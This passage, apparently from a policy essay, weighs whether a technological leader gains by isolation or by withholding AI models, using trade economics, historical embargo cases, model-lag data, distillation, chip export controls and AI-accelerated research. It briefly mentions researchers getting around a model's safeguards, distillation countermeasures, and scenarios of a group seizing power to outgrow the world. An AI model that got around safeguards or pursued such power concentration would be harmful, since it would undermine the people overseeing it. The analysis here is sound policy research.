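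Large countries therefore lose much less from isolation than small ones. A company would lose far more than either. If a company made only a tenth of what it used, and the formula applied to companies as it does to countries, it would lose 37 percent with ε = 5. This supports both Christiano's argument that an AI project can't get far without the rest of the economy and his concession that a major power might.

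The formula assumes that the economy has had time to adjust. Imports for home use were about 12.5 percent of American GNP in 1807, so with ε = 5 the formula implies a loss of 2.6 percent. Irwin's estimate is nearly twice as high, even though some trade continued. One likely reason is that Americans had only a year to find other work and other suppliers. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare point out that a sudden end to trade would cost more at first, and less as workers and capital slowly moved to new uses.

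### Inputs with no ready substitute

The formula also uses a single elasticity, ε, for everything a country imports, even though foreign T-shirts are easy to replace and a foreign chipmaking machine may have no substitute. Ossa (2012), in *Why Trade Matters After All*, shows that averaging over such goods understates the loss, because the loss depends on 1/ε, which becomes very large as ε approaches zero.

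Suppose a country spends equal amounts on the products of ten industries and imports 7 percent of each. If ε is 5 in every industry, the country loses 1.4 percent of its income by ending trade. If ε is instead 5.5 in nine industries and 0.5 in the tenth, the average is still 5, but the loss rises to 2.6 percent. If ε is 0.1 in the tenth industry and slightly higher in the others to keep the average at 5, the loss is 8.1 percent, most of it due to the tenth industry.

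Ossa estimated separate elasticities for 251 traded industries and applied them to the world's 49 largest economies and a combined "rest of the world." With a single elasticity, the typical country's income was 16.5 percent higher with trade than without it. Using separate elasticities and accounting for services and for goods that firms use as inputs raised this to 55.9 percent. A country with gains that large would lose about 36 percent of its present income if it ended trade. On average, the most important tenth of industries accounted for about 90 percent of the gains, measured in logarithms.

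These results depend heavily on how finely the calculation divides the economy. With 28 traded industries instead of 251, Ossa's estimate for the typical country fell from 55.9 to 35.2 percent. Levchenko and Zhang found that calculations with one sector understate the gains, especially where some sectors are much more productive than others.

The United States would lose less from isolation than the typical country. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report estimated losses of 1.8 percent of national income with a single sector, 4.4 percent with many sectors, and 8.3 percent when the model also includes inputs that firms buy from one another. These inputs make the country more dependent on trade than its import bill alone would show. For instance, a car built in the United States may have a German transmission. The import share rises from about 8 to 12 percent when it counts the foreign work inside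 American products and the American work that goes abroad and comes back.

If research spending fell in line with income, an 8 percent loss of income would slow the leader's progress by about 8 percent. Isolation would still be worthwhile in the earlier example, where the leader could give up to a fifth of its growth to halve what the follower learns. For a country as large as the United States, losing ordinary imports is therefore unlikely to determine whether isolation is worthwhile, but losing a few critical inputs might.

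The formula fails for an input that a country doesn't make. No American company makes machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, so the domestic share of spending on them is zero. If these machines counted as a separate industry, the formula would give a loss of 100 percent of national income, however little the country spent on them. The real loss would be much smaller, because the country could keep using the machines it had, make older kinds of chips, or eventually learn to build the machines. Its size depends on how long the learning takes, which trade data can't show.

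Davidson writes in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the rest of the world that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it might have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has learned before it could produce more advanced chips. He assumes for the sake of argument that output would fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, but offers no calculation to support that figure.

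Even a fall that large might not last long if AI made growth very fast. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes 37 years to triple its output. One that doubles every year takes 19 months, and one that doubles every week takes 11 days. Davidson therefore thinks a country might accept the loss, or avoid most of it by withdrawing gradually, so that its output kept growing, but more slowly for a time.

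The missing input may be what makes fast growth possible, which would weaken this argument. If an economy can't double every year without new chips, it can't count on that growth until it has replaced the machines that make them. Davidson also assumes that everyone's output falls equally, which leaves the leader's share of world output unchanged. But if other countries kept trading with one another, each would lose only its trade with the leader, while the leader would lose all of its trade.

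### Ideas from abroad

Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, tried to measure how much countries gain from research done elsewhere. For each of 22 countries, they added up past research spending to get a stock of domestic research. They then averaged the research stocks of the country's trade partners, giving more weight to partners from which it imported more, to get a stock of foreign research. Their simplest equation is

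log *F* = *a* + *b* log *S*_d + *f* log *S*_f,

where *F* is productivity, *S*_d and *S*_f are the domestic and foreign research stocks, and *a*, *b* and *f* are numbers estimated from the data.

The equation implies that productivity grows at *b* times the growth rate of the domestic research stock plus *f* times that of the foreign stock. As a hypothetical example, suppose both stocks grow by 5 percent a year, *b* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.05. Productivity then grows by 0.75 percent a year. A country that kept the foreign ideas it already had but got no new ones would grow by 0.5 percent. It would fall further behind its old path every year, which is why losing foreign ideas can eventually matter more than losing foreign goods.

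Coe and Helpman found that domestic and foreign research both had large effects on productivity, and that foreign research mattered most in the smaller countries. The published version, *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), adds that foreign research had a stronger effect the more open a country was to trade.

They also estimated that trade partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies. Each of the seven also benefited from research in the other six, so a government that withdrew from trade to stop this leakage and preserve its lead might lose those benefits as well.

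It is less clear that trade carries the ideas. Keller (1996), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?*, replaced the real import shares with random ones, so a country might appear to buy mostly from a partner it hardly traded with. If ideas travel with goods, this should have weakened the results. Instead, the random shares often gave larger and more precise estimates of the benefit from foreign R&D. In the published version, Keller reports that they also explained more of the differences in productivity between countries.

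Coe and Hoffmaister (1999), in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, replied that Keller's random trade shares weren't random enough. Each country in the sample had 21 partners. If Keller drew all the shares in the same way, each would tend to be around 5 percent, and the foreign research stock would be close to a simple average of the other countries' research. When Coe and Hoffmaister used random shares without this property, they no longer found a benefit from foreign research.

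The reply defends the finding that foreign research matters, but it doesn't show that the benefits come through imports. A plain average of the world's research seems to predict productivity at least as well as an average weighted by trade, as we would expect if ideas spread mainly through publications, students and visiting engineers rather than imports. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2009) later confirmed the original study's main results with new estimates. It also found that how much a country benefits from foreign research depends on its institutions, such as patent protection.

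If ideas spread mainly through people and publications, a leading country could restrict trade in sensitive goods and still learn from abroad, as long as its scientists kept reading and traveling. But those restrictions would do little to stop its own ideas from getting out.

*The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (Buera and Oberfield, 2020) gives a reason to think that trade helps growth. In its model, inventors combine their own ideas with what they learn from others, including the firms that sell in their market. Trade replaces less productive domestic sellers with better foreign ones, so inventors have better examples to learn from. A country that closes its borders therefore grows more slowly than others for a long time. Eventually it grows as fast as they do again, but from a lower level of knowledge.

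Foreign competition can also affect research in other ways, but the evidence is mixed. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite one study in which competition from Chinese imports led European firms to innovate more, and another in which it led American firms to innovate less.

A technological leader has less to learn from abroad than other countries do, because it already knows most of what they know. But in Kokotajlo's example, even the leading project gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public discoveries. If isolation cut it off from a tenth of those ideas, its progress would slow by 9 percent.

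### Secrecy and research at home

Secrecy can slow research even in a country that still gets foreign ideas. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered secrecy for about 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not describe their inventions publicly or apply for foreign patents, and the office stopped examining their applications. The government lifted nearly all the orders together when the war ended.

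Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that the orders helped keep the technology out of public view, as the government intended, but also reduced later inventions that built on the secret ones and held back commercial use. The orders were meant to slow the country's enemies, but they also slowed some of its own progress, because American inventors were among those who could have built on the secret inventions.

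The comparison is limited evidence about AI. The orders lasted a few years at most, so a permanent policy might do more harm. The government could also still pass a secret invention to the military contractors that needed it. An AI company that publishes nothing but lets its staff share everything would probably lose less, because its researchers could still build on all of the company's work and it would miss only the improvements outsiders would have made.

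Dividing the staff into separate groups slows research more. Suppose again that a method has ten plausible versions and only one works. Two teams that share their results and never test the same version need three rounds of tests on average to find it. Two teams that work in secret sometimes repeat each other's tests, so they need an average of 3.85 rounds before either succeeds. If the successful team can't tell the other, each must find the working version alone, which takes 5.5 rounds on average.

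Secrecy of this kind adds a similar delay to every project, so it lowers the growth rate.

### French cotton under the blockade

Isolation can also speed up a rival's progress. During the Napoleonic Wars, France tried to shut British goods out of Europe. British cotton yarn was much cheaper than French yarn because British mills had mechanized earlier. The French policy reduced the British competition that French spinners faced, much as a British refusal to sell would have.

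Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared regions that the Napoleonic blockade affected differently. British goods still reached the Continent, but traders had to use different routes, which made British yarn much more expensive in the north of the French Empire than in the south. If protection helps a new industry, mechanized spinning should have grown more where the cost of trading with Britain rose more.

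The better-protected regions did add more mechanized spinning capacity, and they still had more of it long after the blockade ended. They also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the 19th century. Because the comparison is between regions, it can't show by itself how much France as a whole gained. Some of the growth in the north may have displaced growth in the south.

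American cotton mills gained much less in the same years. The embargo made British cloth scarce in the United States, but it lasted only 14 months, and output hardly changed. French spinners had protection for years, long enough to build mills and learn to run them. They already had access to British machines through emigrants and smugglers, and the blockade gave them the customers they had lacked. A short interruption may therefore do a leader little harm, while a long one can create a competitor, especially in a country that already knows how the technology works.

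Reopening trade may not remove an industry that rivals have already built. The northern mills survived the return of British competition, but the machine makers of Zurich reportedly gave up when Britain relaxed its export controls. Rivals are most likely to survive if they have had time to lower their costs.

### American satellites after 1999

In the 1990s, American companies led the world in building commercial communications satellites and often launched them on Chinese rockets. Some companies helped investigate failed launches, and critics said this taught China how to build better rockets and missiles. Congress responded with a law that, starting in 1999, put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons.

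A company now needed a license from the State Department to export a satellite or many of its parts, and even to discuss technical details with foreign customers. The rules also covered foreign satellites that contained American parts, so no one could launch such a satellite in China without American permission. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering satellites advertised as free of parts covered by the American rules. Chinese rockets launched several of them.

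American manufacturers' share of the world market fell in the following years, and the industry blamed the export rules. Customers complained of delays and uncertainty, and some suppliers outside the United States advertised that buyers could avoid American licenses. The restrictions had given foreign companies a reason to design their own versions of parts they had previously bought.

There is dispute over how much of the decline the rules caused. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after 2000, and orders for satellites fell with it. European manufacturers had also been improving for years with government support, and would probably have gained ground without the rules. The worldwide slump could explain a fall in American sales, but it would explain the fall in American market share only if American companies' customers had cut back more than other buyers.

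Market share is also an unreliable measure in an industry with so few sales. If customers worldwide order 20 large satellites in a year and three of those orders go to Europe instead of the United States, the American share falls by 15 percentage points. A few customers' decisions could therefore look like the effect of a new policy.

In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to less restrictive export rules, while still barring exports to China. By then foreign manufacturers had spent 15 years learning to build satellites without American parts. The stricter rules may have kept some useful knowledge from China's rocket engineers. A full account would have to weigh that benefit against the lost sales, but nobody has measured the benefit convincingly.

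### How hard rivals push back

A follower can cancel the benefit of isolation by doing more research of its own. In the earlier example where isolation slows growth only slightly, raising the follower's rate of innovation from 0.30 to 0.35 would be enough to return the capability ratio to its level under trade.

How strongly a follower responds depends on how much it needs the technology. Buyers could delay ordering a satellite, but they may not be willing to wait for AI. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI will raise annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade, depending on the country. In the paper's model, countries that are slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with its help, but they need to adopt it widely to stay competitive. A country that lost access to foreign AI would have to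 build its own or give up part of those gains every year.

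## Selling AI while holding part of it back

The American companies with the best AI models have chosen a middle course between full openness and isolation. They sell access to their models in most countries but keep the weights private, and they sometimes withhold their newest model from most customers for weeks or months. The US government generally allows these sales but restricts exports of the chips that a rival would need to catch up.

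### How long AI leads have lasted

Selling access has not ended the American lead. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 the best model was always American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026.

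These figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI calculates the lag as the time since a closed model first outscored the best open-weight model available that day. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

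In the four-month average, an open-weight model counts as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, because the scores are uncertain. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag is six months. A rougher method, dividing the average gap in scores by the yearly rise in the best score, gives nearly seven months. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

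All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the clock-time lead measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal if both sides advance at the same steady speed. But a follower that is 8 points behind and gains only 10 points a year needs almost ten months to reach the leader's present score, however quickly the leader gained those 8 points.

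A short backward-looking lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis in June 2026. That matched an American model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

The choice of tests matters even more, as the table shows. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the figures for cybersecurity and furniture assembly, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

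| Model | Tests | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Chosen by the US government, some of them private | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mostly agent tasks and short coding problems | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A broad mix (ECI, preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Best open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
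| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Progress Index | About 3 months |

Developers report the tests on which their models do well. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding (building what users see on a website), and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the ECI, a broader measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

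Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer still at its launch in October, when it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By early December it trailed the leading closed models by more than 10 points on a later version of the index.

Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the lead of closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The index also can't include unreleased models.

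### Why the lag doesn't reveal its cause

A follower can be seven months behind for different reasons. In the catch-up model, if the leader grows at 0.5 a year, a follower that would grow at 0.3 on its own and learns from the leader at a speed *c* of 0.59 settles seven months behind. So does a follower that would grow at 0.45 on its own and has a *c* of only 0.15. The leader supplies 40 percent of the first follower's progress and 10 percent of the second's. Halving *c* would be worth giving up as much as 20 percent of the leader's growth against the first follower, but only 5 percent against the second.

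The lag also can't show which channel the knowledge came through. Over the same few years, Chinese laboratories distilled American models, read published research, hired experienced people and rented more processors. All of these would have shortened the lag.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, with 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain this weakness, which would make sense because safeguards like those on Claude Fable 5 make it hard for rivals to collect examples of cyber skills to train on. But open-weight models are also about seven months behind at furniture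 assembly, which nobody has a reason to block.

Epoch AI argues that computing power is the most important factor. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A new method that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so to catch up, a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't meet that condition. A shortage of processors pushes a laboratory to be efficient and to try risky ideas that a company with enormous training runs might avoid. But testing ideas takes computing power, and some inventions save more of it when models are larger. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power, developed many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models. Copying methods helps both sides, since the leaders can learn from open-weight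 models too. Distillation favors the follower, but probably not by enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

Epoch AI thinks the gap in total computing power has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the lag hasn't changed much. This is weak evidence that computing power determines the lag, because the lag would also stay constant if distillation or hiring continued at a steady rate. Individual models can also differ greatly from the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing power to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

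The restrictions of late 2026 may provide better evidence. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, the company responded to the restrictions partly by improving its own research.

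### Selling answers but not weights

An AI company loses little revenue by keeping its model's weights private, since most customers only want answers. This also prevents customers from copying the model outright or removing its safeguards, though it doesn't stop distillation. The company does lose customers who want to run a model on their own machines or adapt it freely, and who now have good alternatives such as Kimi K3. In July, a typical task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, compared with $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

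Moonshot gives foreign rivals far more by publishing its model's weights than it would by providing only answers, but it also gets users it might not otherwise reach. Prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). A follower has less to lose from openness than a leader does, because the leader already knows most of what the follower's model contains.

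Most of the companies that keep their weights private also have more computing power than those that publish them, so they would probably be ahead even if everyone published. The lag of open-weight models therefore doesn't measure how much keeping weights private protects a lead.

A company can also release a model but hold back one of its abilities. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write programs that exploit security flaws (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This loses few sales, but it suits dangerous skills better than commercially valuable ones, because customers want the model for its valuable skills.

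### Chosen customers and internal use

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was unusually good at hacking. The organizations were to use it to secure their software. The restriction could also have prevented copying, since a distiller first needs an account, though that wasn't its purpose. Epoch AI says distillation may not keep followers close, partly because developers might sell their strongest models only to selected customers.

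According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its limited release on April 7, though perhaps not to the same version. On June 9 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, which scored about as well, on general sale. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, but almost five months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. Its estimated ECI score was still lower, at about 155.5 compared with 161 for Mythos Preview. From the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 projected that they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the limited release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

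This doesn't show how much the restriction slowed anyone down, because nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought answers from Mythos Preview in April.

The catch-up model gives an idea of what a delay might achieve. Suppose the follower learns only from models on sale, and the leader withholds each new model for *d* years. The follower settles at its usual distance behind the models on sale, which are themselves *d* years behind the leader's best. The delay therefore adds directly to the clock-time lead:

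lead = *d* + ln(1 + (*g* − *r*)/*c*)/*g*.

In the earlier trade example, the lead was 4.4 months. Withholding every model for three months would raise it to 7.4 months, or to 6.7 months if lost sales cut the leader's growth from 0.5 to 0.45. The capability ratio would also be higher than under full trade unless the leader's growth fell below about 0.39. In practice, a delay would achieve less, because spies and departing staff can pass on knowledge of unreleased models.

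A company can still benefit from a model it keeps internal by using it for its own work, but it gives up sales of its best product and learns less about how customers would use it. Releasing the model only to selected customers is a compromise, because they can pay for it and report problems.

People can easily overestimate how good unreleased models are. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 but were holding them back because the law was unclear, and that releasing them would have ended talk of China catching up. By October both model lines were on sale, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, while GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53. That index favors agent tasks and short coding problems, so the American models may have led on other kinds of work.

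### Limiting chips and exporting AI technology

Limits on chip exports make knowledge harder to use, though they don't keep it secret. A laboratory with too few chips can run fewer experiments, and it takes longer to train a model even if it has good distilled answers. In the catch-up model, both *r* and *c* fall.

American chip controls had a large gap until recently, because a Chinese company could rent processors in another country without importing them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers need a license if they use the controlled chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil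 and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

The immediate cost falls on chipmakers and foreign data centers, not on the AI developers whose lead the rule protects. American developers might benefit. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 processor had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The price may have fallen for other reasons too.

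Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new model starts out five months behind the leader and falls further behind until the next one appears. Releasing a model every year instead of every six months would then raise the average lag from eight months to 11, even if the later models are no further behind when they come out.

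The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American companies' defenses and the government's rule as a joint attack on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. But the rule took effect only on November 19, and the forecasts of delay come from unnamed people, so its effect is still unknown. Earlier controls did not prevent Kimi K3. Epoch AI expects the gap not to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty in making enough of its own chips. It is less sure after that, since Chinese companies might smuggle chips or China might learn to make enough of them.

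In October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model abroad, but not one that sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have simpler licensing.

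China's draft controls would thus protect much the same things as American companies do, keeping weights and methods at home while Chinese companies sell their models' answers abroad. The controls would mainly hurt Chinese companies whose foreign customers want a model installed on their own machines. There was no evidence of the controls' effect because they were only a draft. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal.

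### How sales pay for computing power

If computing power matters most, the main thing a company loses by withholding a model is the processors that its sales would have paid for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August. At $7.19 an hour each, that would rent about a million B300 processors for a year. The $1 billion or so that DeepMind was losing each year in Kokotajlo's 2019 example would rent about 16,000. A backer would now need far more money to replace the sales of a leading AI company.

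Epoch AI wrote in April that AI companies were not yet profitable, mainly because of research costs, so investors were covering what sales did not. Large technology companies also build data centers and rent the computing power to AI developers. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers and the equipment and energy for them. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

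Investors could fund a company while it withholds a model for a time, but they generally expect sales later. They may accept a three-month delay if it leads to a stronger product. A company that planned never to sell its best models would need backers with another motive, such as a government.

A company that withholds a new model still earns revenue from its older ones. If Anthropic delayed a model by three months and customers who provided a fifth of its revenue went elsewhere until the release, it would lose about $3.3 billion, enough to rent roughly 200,000 B300 processors for those three months. The loss would be smaller if no competitor had a better model. Judging by Anthropic's August revenue, it seems that keeping Mythos Preview from most customers in the spring did not greatly damage its sales.

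This is a narrower form of Christiano's objection to hoarding, since the company still trades but earns less from its newest model. A competitor that gets the lost revenue can buy more computing power, so the company may fall behind at home while its country gains on foreign rivals.

### Who would hold back

A company can gain more from selling its model than it loses from the resulting damage to the country's lead. Suppose five American companies have equally good models. If one stops selling, a foreign laboratory can distill the other four and learn nearly as much, so the company loses its revenue and does almost nothing to protect the lead. If all five stopped, the laboratory would lose its source, but each company would then be tempted to become the only seller.

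Davidson raises this coordination problem in his essay for Forethought. The competing AI companies might not earn much from their foreign sales. In his example of German factories that build new robots, the manufacturers could bargain down the price of AI and keep most of the gains. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price, so it could trade less and still earn more.

Davidson therefore expects a serious attempt to hold technology back only from an actor that can control all the sellers. This could be a government, a group of allied countries or a small group that had seized power. A monopoly could also do it, since no competitor would take its customers. But if the US banned foreign sales, foreign customers could turn to Chinese companies, and many Americans would dislike excluding other democracies to make their own country dominant.

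If people or countries with 51 percent of the world economy can form an alliance to outgrow the other 49 percent, some of them might later combine to outgrow the rest of the alliance. Members who fear this may refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear, and that a single national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

The US government has already restrained more than one company. According to Fortune (2026), it temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. The concern was security, as it was in Anthropic's own decision about Mythos Preview. Fortune wrote that Kimi K3 could lead the government either to loosen its controls, so that American companies stayed ahead, or to act more harshly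 against Chinese developers.

One reply to Davidson is that a single company can already choose to hold back a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a monopoly or an agreement with OpenAI, and it could keep selling older models in the meantime. A company that is clearly ahead loses little revenue this way, because its customers can't buy anything better elsewhere.

But a company can withhold its best model without losing many customers only while it leads its closest competitor, which is usually another American company. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Fable 5, while Chinese developers were about five months behind on the ECI. A company that withheld its best model until Chinese developers had nearly caught up would lose customers to OpenAI or Google long before then.

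## Whether copying keeps pace when AI does the research

A company that withholds its best model from customers can still use it for its own AI research. If that makes the research much faster, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability. But rivals can also use their own AI to copy the leader's work.

In a 2025 discussion of Davidson's essay on outgrowing the rest of the world, Kokotajlo and Davidson debated which effect would be stronger. They considered a leader whose technology advances 100 times faster than normal because AI does the research.

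### Human copiers and AI copiers

Kokotajlo returned to his 2019 argument that leaks would not speed up as much as research. Engineers need about as long as they always did to reverse-engineer a new product, even if its designers now work 100 times faster.

A copy that takes a year to make is obsolete when it is finished, because the leader has meanwhile made a century of ordinary progress. Even a copy made in a month would be about eight years out of date. Kokotajlo also thought that human engineers would be unable to copy some products at all, because they would not understand how the products worked or could not master the manufacturing.

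Kokotajlo expected leaks through staff to almost stop once AI does the sensitive work, because no human employee would know the secrets well enough to sell them or take them to a competitor. He thought a leader could stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than it could stop a whole industry's workers. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he doubted that they had ever been the main way knowledge reached rivals. He thought OpenAI had probably helped its rivals more by selling its o1 model and publishing about it, though he acknowledged that spies might be unusually important in AI.

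Davidson's main reply was that copying is also a kind of design work. A copier starts with clues that the inventor didn't have, such as a sample of the product or access to an AI service. If AI makes designing from scratch 100 times faster, it should speed up designing from clues at least as much.

They turned out to be imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had pictured human engineers trying to copy the work of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, while Davidson had pictured followers with powerful AI of their own. In Davidson's scenario, the United States develops superintelligence first, China is six months behind, and European companies can buy AI from both. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might become almost 100 times faster if countries such as Germany and Brazil had an AI workforce as good as the leader's, but he didn't expect them to have one in time.

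The disagreement was now mostly about how much worse a follower's AI would be if it were six months behind. Kokotajlo made a rough estimate from AI 2027, a scenario he helped write. When the leader's AI makes algorithms improve 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches top human researchers. Later in the scenario, AI speeds up the leader's research about 100 times as much as the follower's.

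Davidson thought that a six-month lead in such a scenario might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more intelligently. He agreed that a German company using Chinese AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. Kokotajlo had very little confidence in the scenario's details.

A follower might also be able to rent the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader's products. Davidson thought this would depend on whether the same company had developed both the AI and the products. If one American company had developed both, it would have good reason to refuse to rent out the AI. If it instead sold the AI to other American companies that used it to invent the products, it could profit by also selling it to German companies that wanted to copy them. The US government would then have to step in to protect the inventors.

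### Tenfold faster research in the catch-up model

In the catch-up model, the result depends heavily on which rates speed up. The first row of the table repeats the earlier trade example, and the other rows multiply some of its rates. The last column uses Benhabib and Spiegel's other version of the model, in which the follower can never learn more than *c* per year from the leader, however far behind it is.

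| What AI speeds up | *g* | *r* | *c* | Capability ratio | Clock-time lead | Ratio if learning is limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.4 months | 1.25 |
| All research and copying, tenfold | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1.2 | 13 days | 1.25 |
| Leader's work tenfold, follower's research and copying fivefold | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 months | 3.3 |
| Research on both sides tenfold, but not copying | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 months | Grows without limit |
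| Only the leader's research, tenfold | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 5.7 | 4.2 months | Grows without limit |

If research and copying both become ten times faster, as Davidson expected when both sides have good AI, the capability ratio stays at 1.2 and the clock-time lead shrinks from 4.4 months to 13 days. If only research speeds up, the ratio rises to 3, but the clock-time lead still falls to 2.6 months. This would suit a leader that wants to be much stronger than its rivals, but not one that wants time to stop and test its AI for safety.

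The last row is closest to what Kokotajlo had in mind, and the two versions of the model give completely different results for it. In the original version, the follower keeps up with a leader advancing ten times faster than before, because a larger gap gives it more to copy. This conflicts with Kokotajlo's argument that human engineers can't take apart more products a month just because more exist. In the version with limited learning, the follower never grows faster than 1.3 a year while the leader grows at 5, so the ratio eventually rises about fortyfold each year.

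With limited learning, a follower keeps up only if *r* + *c* is larger than *g*. In the trade example *r* + *c* is 1.3 and *g* is 0.5, so the follower can keep up with somewhat weaker AI. The speedup AI gives its research and copying must be more than 38 percent of the speedup AI gives the leader's research. If the leader's research becomes ten times faster, the follower's research and copying must become about four times faster. AI half as useful as the leader's would be enough, but AI a hundredth as useful, as in Kokotajlo's reading of AI 2027, would not. The 38 percent comes from invented rates and would be higher for a follower that was worse at learning from the leader.

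### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

The best evidence on how fast the leader is moving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the test results, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

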